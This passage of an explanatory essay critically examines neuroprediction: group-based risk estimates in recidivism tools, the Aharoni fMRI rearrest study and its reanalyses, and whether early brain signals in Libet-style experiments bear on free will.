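A third possibility is that the woman's brain settles every press early, but the recording is so noisy that the decoder identifies her choice correctly only 60% of the time. As in the dispute over the readiness potential, better recordings would improve the predictions in that case, but not if her brain only leans slightly toward one choice at that moment.

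Averages across people are ambiguous in the same way, which is another reason to report each person's score. If 20 people made 100 presses each and were each 60% predictable, their scores would fall roughly between 50% and 70%. The average would also be 60% if four were perfectly predictable and the other 16 not at all, but those four would score 100% and most of the others between 40% and 60%.

### The group behind an individual's probability

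A person can press a button hundreds of times in an experiment, but a particular release from prison happens only once. Suppose 60% of a group of released prisoners are rearrested. Each of them may have had a 60% chance of rearrest, or 60% may have been certain to be rearrested and the rest certain not to be. Their outcomes alone cannot show which is true, because each person has only one. Researchers can learn more only by finding information that divides the group into subgroups with higher and lower rearrest rates.

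A person belongs to many groups, and each gives a different probability. Imagine a 24-year-old man with a steady job who has been released from prison. Suppose the rearrest rate is 60% for released men his age, 35% for released men of any age with steady jobs, and 45% for released men his age with steady jobs. All three figures can be correct. The last uses the most information about him, but if it comes from only 20 men, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 67%. Adding a brain measure would narrow the group further, leaving even fewer men to estimate the rate from.

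These differences can be large. Allen's dissertation, *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism* (2021), cites official American figures in which 67.6% of people aged 21 or under were rearrested within eight years of release, compared with 13.4% of those aged 65 or over.

The choice of group also affects risk tools that courts and clinics already use. Static-99R converts a score into a probability of another sexual offence. *A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders* reports that the number of reoffenders predicted from its own cohort over five years was 30% lower than the number expected from the tool's routine reference sample. With the same reduction, a score that meant a 10% risk in the routine sample would mean about 7% in the study's cohort. The cohort had only 100 people and the difference was not statistically significant, but someone using the tool would still have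 to choose which group's figure to use.

*Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* describes a similar adjustment to OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of violent reoffending. The researchers tested it on 9,072 people in Dutch prisons and 6,329 on probation. They adapted its probabilities to the Netherlands while assuming each risk factor had the same effect as before. Two people with the same risk factors could therefore receive different probabilities if they lived in different countries.

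Haveman, Jin and van Dongen (2026), in *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare*, describe inferring one person's risk from a group's rate as the group-to-individual problem, and note that it affects existing risk tools as well as brain measures. A relevant, well-measured group rate is still better than a guess for predicting whether a particular man will be rearrested, but it doesn't justify the certainty that the psychiatrists claimed about Barefoot.

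### Brain activity and rearrest

*Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known attempt to forecast rearrest from brain activity. The researchers used fMRI to scan 96 men in two New Mexico prisons before their release. The men watched letters flash on a screen and had to press a button for every X but not for a K. Because 84% of the letters were X's, pressing became a habit, and the men wrongly pressed for about a quarter of the K's.

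For each man, the researchers subtracted activity during correct presses from activity during these errors. They measured this difference in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that helps people notice and correct mistakes. They had used scans of 102 healthy adults to choose the exact location beforehand, so the choice did not depend on who was later rearrested.

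A background-check company then searched arrest records up to 2011. About 53% of the men had at least one new arrest, not counting minor parole and probation violations. When Aharoni and colleagues divided the men at the median brain response, the rearrest rate was 60% in the low-activity half and 46% in the high-activity half.

With 48 men in each half, these rates correspond to 29 and 22 rearrests. Predicting rearrest for every man with low activity and no rearrest for every man with high activity would have been right for 55 of the 96 men, or 57%. Predicting rearrest for everyone would have been right for 51. The brain measure therefore adds four correct predictions, on the same data that the researchers used to set the dividing line.

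A gap of 29 to 22 would also arise by chance about one time in seven. Aharoni and colleagues had stronger evidence because they analysed how soon each arrest came and accounted for other risk factors: age, two scores from a psychopathy checklist and their interaction, alcohol and drug problems, and errors on the task. They did not include criminal record separately because previous arrests already counted towards one of the psychopathy scores. Lower brain activity was still associated with earlier rearrest (p < 0.001), while activity in a comparison region did not predict it.

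### What a doubled hazard means

The analysis used Cox regression, which models the hazard, the rate at which new arrests occur among people who have not yet had one:

hazard at time t = h₀(t) × exp(b₁ × brain activity + b₂ × age + …).

Here h₀(t) is the hazard for a person whose measures are all average, and the b's are the weights. A hazard ratio compares the hazards of two people who differ in one measure. Aharoni and colleagues found that each unit of lower brain activity multiplied the hazard by 1.96, with the other factors held constant.

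Doubling a hazard does not double the share of people who are eventually rearrested. If the hazard ratio stays constant over time, the shares who avoid rearrest are related by

share avoiding rearrest in group 2 = (share in group 1)^(hazard ratio).

If 46% of one group are rearrested, 54% are not. In a group with twice the hazard, 0.54², or 29%, would avoid rearrest and 71% would be rearrested. Doubling 46% would wrongly give 92%. The actual rate in the low-activity half was 60%, which implies a hazard ratio of only about 1.5 if follow-up was equally long. This is lower than 1.96 partly because the two halves did not differ by exactly one unit and partly because the comparison does not adjust for age or the other factors.

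A later review, *Neurobiological Correlates in Forensic Assessment*, nevertheless reports that high activity leads to "recurrence rates that are half" those of people with low activity.

Even a true doubling would leave most of the uncertainty about whether a particular man will be rearrested. In the example above, 29% of the higher-risk group avoid rearrest, and 46% of the lower-risk group are rearrested. Aharoni and colleagues wrote that their results did not address whether the measure is suitable for predictions about individuals. They doubted that brain measures alone could outperform existing risk tools, and thought the measures could more plausibly be used to decide who gets treatment than to decide sentences.

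The study also could not address future violence, which Barefoot's jury was asked to consider. Only nine of the 96 men were rearrested for a violent offence, too few for a separate analysis.

### Reanalyses of the same men

Aharoni and colleagues published their data, and Poldrack (2013) used them in *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?* to test how well the model predicts outcomes for men it was not fitted to. Poldrack and the statistician Jeanette Mumford repeated ten-fold cross-validation 100 times and calculated a Brier score averaged over the 48 months after release. A model that gave every man the same forecast scored 0.214. Adding brain activity improved the score to 0.207, and adding age as well improved it to 0.203.

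Brain activity removed about 3% of the error, and brain activity and age together removed about 5%. Poldrack called the gain from brain activity "exceedingly small". The comparison doesn't show how much the scan adds to age, because it includes no score for age alone.

Aharoni and colleagues replied with a second analysis in 2014. According to Allen, the model's AUC was over 0.75 with brain activity and 0.68 without it. If the risk scores follow bell curves of equal width and the groups are the same size, the model would classify about 68% of the men correctly with brain activity and about 63% without it. Poldrack responded that they still had not tested prediction on held-out data as he had in his own analysis.

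Two later studies reported better results using some of the same men. *Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest* (Steele, Claus and colleagues, 2015) combined fMRI with EEG for 45 of them and reached 83% accuracy, compared with 53% for always predicting rearrest. The researchers used nested cross-validation, but they tried four sets of predictors with three statistical methods, and the 83% is the best result. Even if they had planned only that one test, the 95% confidence interval with 45 men would be roughly 72% to 94%.

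Kiehl, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Age of gray matters*, asked whether the apparent age of a man's brain predicts rearrest better than his actual age. They first found 38 features of brain structure that track age, using scans of 1,332 male offenders who were not in the test group. They then took 93 men from the 2013 study, picked the seven features that best separated those who were rearrested from those who were not, and used those seven to predict rearrest in the same 93 men. Choosing features on all the data causes leakage, so the reported improvement over actual age is probably too large.

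A single scan may also be a poor measure of one man. *Studies of Brain Activity Aren't as Useful as Scientists Thought* (Against Child Trafficking, 2020) describes a reanalysis led by Ahmad Hariri at Duke University, which found that fMRI during tasks works well for studying groups but is highly suspect for drawing conclusions about an individual's brain. If two scans of the same men had a correlation of 0.4, about 37% of the men would switch between the high-activity and low-activity halves from one scan to the next, and their forecasts would change without any change in their lives.

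### Tests on new people

Allen, whose dissertation Aharoni supervised, tested the 2013 brain measure on people who had not taken part in that study. Adding brain activity to age and psychopathy scores did not significantly improve predictions of felonies of any kind within four years, either in 213 men or in 248 women. It also did not help predict non-violent felonies in men.

Brain activity did help to predict non-violent felonies in women, but women with high activity were more likely to be rearrested, whereas in the 2013 study men with low activity were. The p-value was 0.046, but Allen's tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09. Adding brain activity raised the AUC from 0.681 to 0.695, so the model ranked about one more pair in every hundred correctly.

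Allen, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women*, followed the same 248 women for longer, almost seven years on average, and again linked high activity to non-violent rearrest. They cite other research in which men's and women's brains responded differently to errors. This difference may explain the reversal, but nobody had predicted the reversal beforehand. The researchers also fitted new weights to the women's data. If they had applied a model from 2013 unchanged, high activity would have lowered the estimated risk, which would probably have made the forecasts for these women worse.

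Other comparisons with ordinary risk factors also suggest small gains. Edwards (2022), in *Psychosocial and Neuroprediction of Criminal Recidivism*, studied 298 women and found that brain data slightly improved on factors such as age, education, drug use and previous imprisonment. Haveman and colleagues describe a study in which previous convictions, long-term cannabis use and aggression contributed most to an accuracy of 68–75%. Biological measures, including brain responses to errors, raised the accuracy to 72–80%.

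Some results are worse than their headline figure suggests. *The role of intimate partner violence perpetrators' resting state functional connectivity* reports 75% accuracy in predicting whether men would reoffend after treatment. The model was right in 82% of the cases where it predicted that a man would not reoffend, but wrong every time it predicted that he would. Predicting that none of the men would reoffend would have been about 83% accurate, without any scan.

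Models without brain data also set a demanding standard, which a scan would have to exceed to add any value. *Development and Validation of a Prediction Tool for Reoffending Risk* used 14 ordinary risk factors to predict any reoffending after an arrest for domestic violence. The model's AUC was 0.76, and between 0.72 and 0.77 in external validation. This is about as good as the 2014 model that used brain activity, although the people and outcomes were different. In 2026, Haveman and colleagues still described the use of brain data to assess risk in forensic care as limited.

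Rearrest is also an imperfect record of what a person decides. People can commit crimes without being caught, or be arrested when they have done nothing. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others, so two people who behave identically can have different chances of arrest. A model that predicts rearrest perfectly might be predicting police attention as well as crime. It would not reveal a decision already present in the brain at the time of the scan, perhaps years before the offence, because a person's work, housing and friends will also affect what they do over those years.

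### Do early signals settle a choice?

Button presses avoid these problems because the outcome is the person's own act and comes within seconds. This is partly why they have become central to arguments about free will. Libet and his colleagues wrote that the brain evidently "decides" to act, or at least to prepare an act, before the person is aware of it. Lavazza lists Francis Crick and Sam Harris among those who have drawn sceptical conclusions about freedom from such research.

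Fischborn reconstructs the argument against free will from two premises. The first is that people's ordinary idea of free will requires that earlier, unconscious brain activity does not determine their decisions. The second is that experiments like Libet's seem to show that it does. If both are true, free will as people ordinarily understand it is an illusion.

The philosopher Alfred Mele disputes the second premise. As Shepherd explains, the early activity in the scanning studies may reflect a bias rather than a decision. A person about to choose between adding and subtracting can still decide either way, even if they are already 60% or 80% inclined to add because of what they did last time or because adding seems more interesting.

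Aaron Schurger, Adina Roskies and Uri Maoz similarly argue in the Scientific American article *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* that anything short of nearly perfect accuracy may be ambiguous, since a decoder could be detecting a tendency. Predicting that someone will brush their teeth tonight, they add, hardly shows that the person lacks free will.

An accuracy of 60% does not prove that a choice was already settled or that the person was only leaning one way. It could reflect a leaning, but it could also come from choices that are settled early one time in five and otherwise unpredictable, or from noisy recordings of choices that are always settled early. Shepherd notes that crude technology limits today's accuracy, which may well rise. The scanning study by Soon and colleagues cannot distinguish between these three explanations, because its decoder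 classified averages of about five button presses and gave no probability for each press.

In *Determined* (2023), the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues against free will by pointing to statistical regularities, such as the effect of a hard childhood on people's later choices, and doesn't rely on brain decoding. Schurger, Roskies and Maoz reply that these regularities predict too weakly to exclude free choices. That is true, but weak prediction doesn't show that the remaining choices are free. Unmeasured causes could account for them, just as weather can follow physical laws and still be too hard to forecast more than a few days ahead.

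Scientific American's *Free Will Is Only an Illusion if You Are, Too* describes a survey of more than 600 people, who tended to regard trivial and important choices as equally free. But the charity experiment by Maoz and colleagues suggests that the brain handles the two kinds of choice differently, so even a decoder that predicted every trivial choice might be of little help in understanding how someone chooses a career.

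### If prediction were perfect

Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, imagine a lightweight cap that records all of a person's brain activity and lets neuroscientists know what the wearer will think, decide and do before the wearer is aware of deciding. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It’s OK if ‘my brain made me do it’*, gave volunteers scenarios of this kind, in which neuroscientists could predict every decision with 100% accuracy. Most volunteers still thought the person in the scenario had free will.

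This result challenges the first premise of the sceptical argument, which is about what people ordinarily mean by free will, but it cannot show that their view is right. Some volunteers may also not have fully accepted the scenario, and may have assumed that the wearer could still surprise the scientists.

Another reason perfect prediction would not settle the matter is that a forecast can be equally accurate whether or not the person's conscious thinking affects her choice. Nahmias's *Your Brain as the Source of Free Will Worth Wanting* gives the example of someone who has until five o'clock to choose between two job offers, A and B. Suppose a scanner correctly predicts at noon that she will take A. The scanner may be detecting how she weighs salary, colleagues and location, and her conscious thinking will lead her to A. Or her brain may have already fixed on A, and the thinking makes no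 difference.

An experiment could separate them. At one o'clock, the company behind offer B unexpectedly doubles the salary. If her thinking matters, she may now choose B, and the noon forecast would then be wrong because the scanner could not have detected news she had not yet received. If she takes A regardless of what she learns, the choice was probably settled by noon. So the sceptic needs to show that the early activity fixes the choice even when the person's reasons change, and perfect predictions in a laboratory where those reasons stay the same would not show that. An essay on Big Questions Online sets a similar standard, saying that early activity would threaten free will if it always determined what people do before conscious thought could have any influence.

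Even then, the answer would depend on what free will means. Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature make everything happen as it does. Compatibilists think people can have free will even if determinism is true, for example because they act on their own reasons. Incompatibilists think determinism rules out free will. The biologist Jerry Coyne takes the incompatibilist view in *Another philosopher redefines free will so we can still have it* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011). He defines free will as the ability to have chosen differently if someone could "rerun the tape of life" with every molecule in the same place.

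On Coyne's definition, determinism rules out free will whether or not anyone can predict a single choice. Perfect forecasts would support determinism but not prove it, since nobody can rerun the same moment to see if the choice changes. A compatibilist could accept the forecasts and still ask whether the person was acting on reasons. Failed forecasts would not help a defender of free will much either, because if a choice is unpredictable only because it depends on random noise in the brain, the person doesn't control it.
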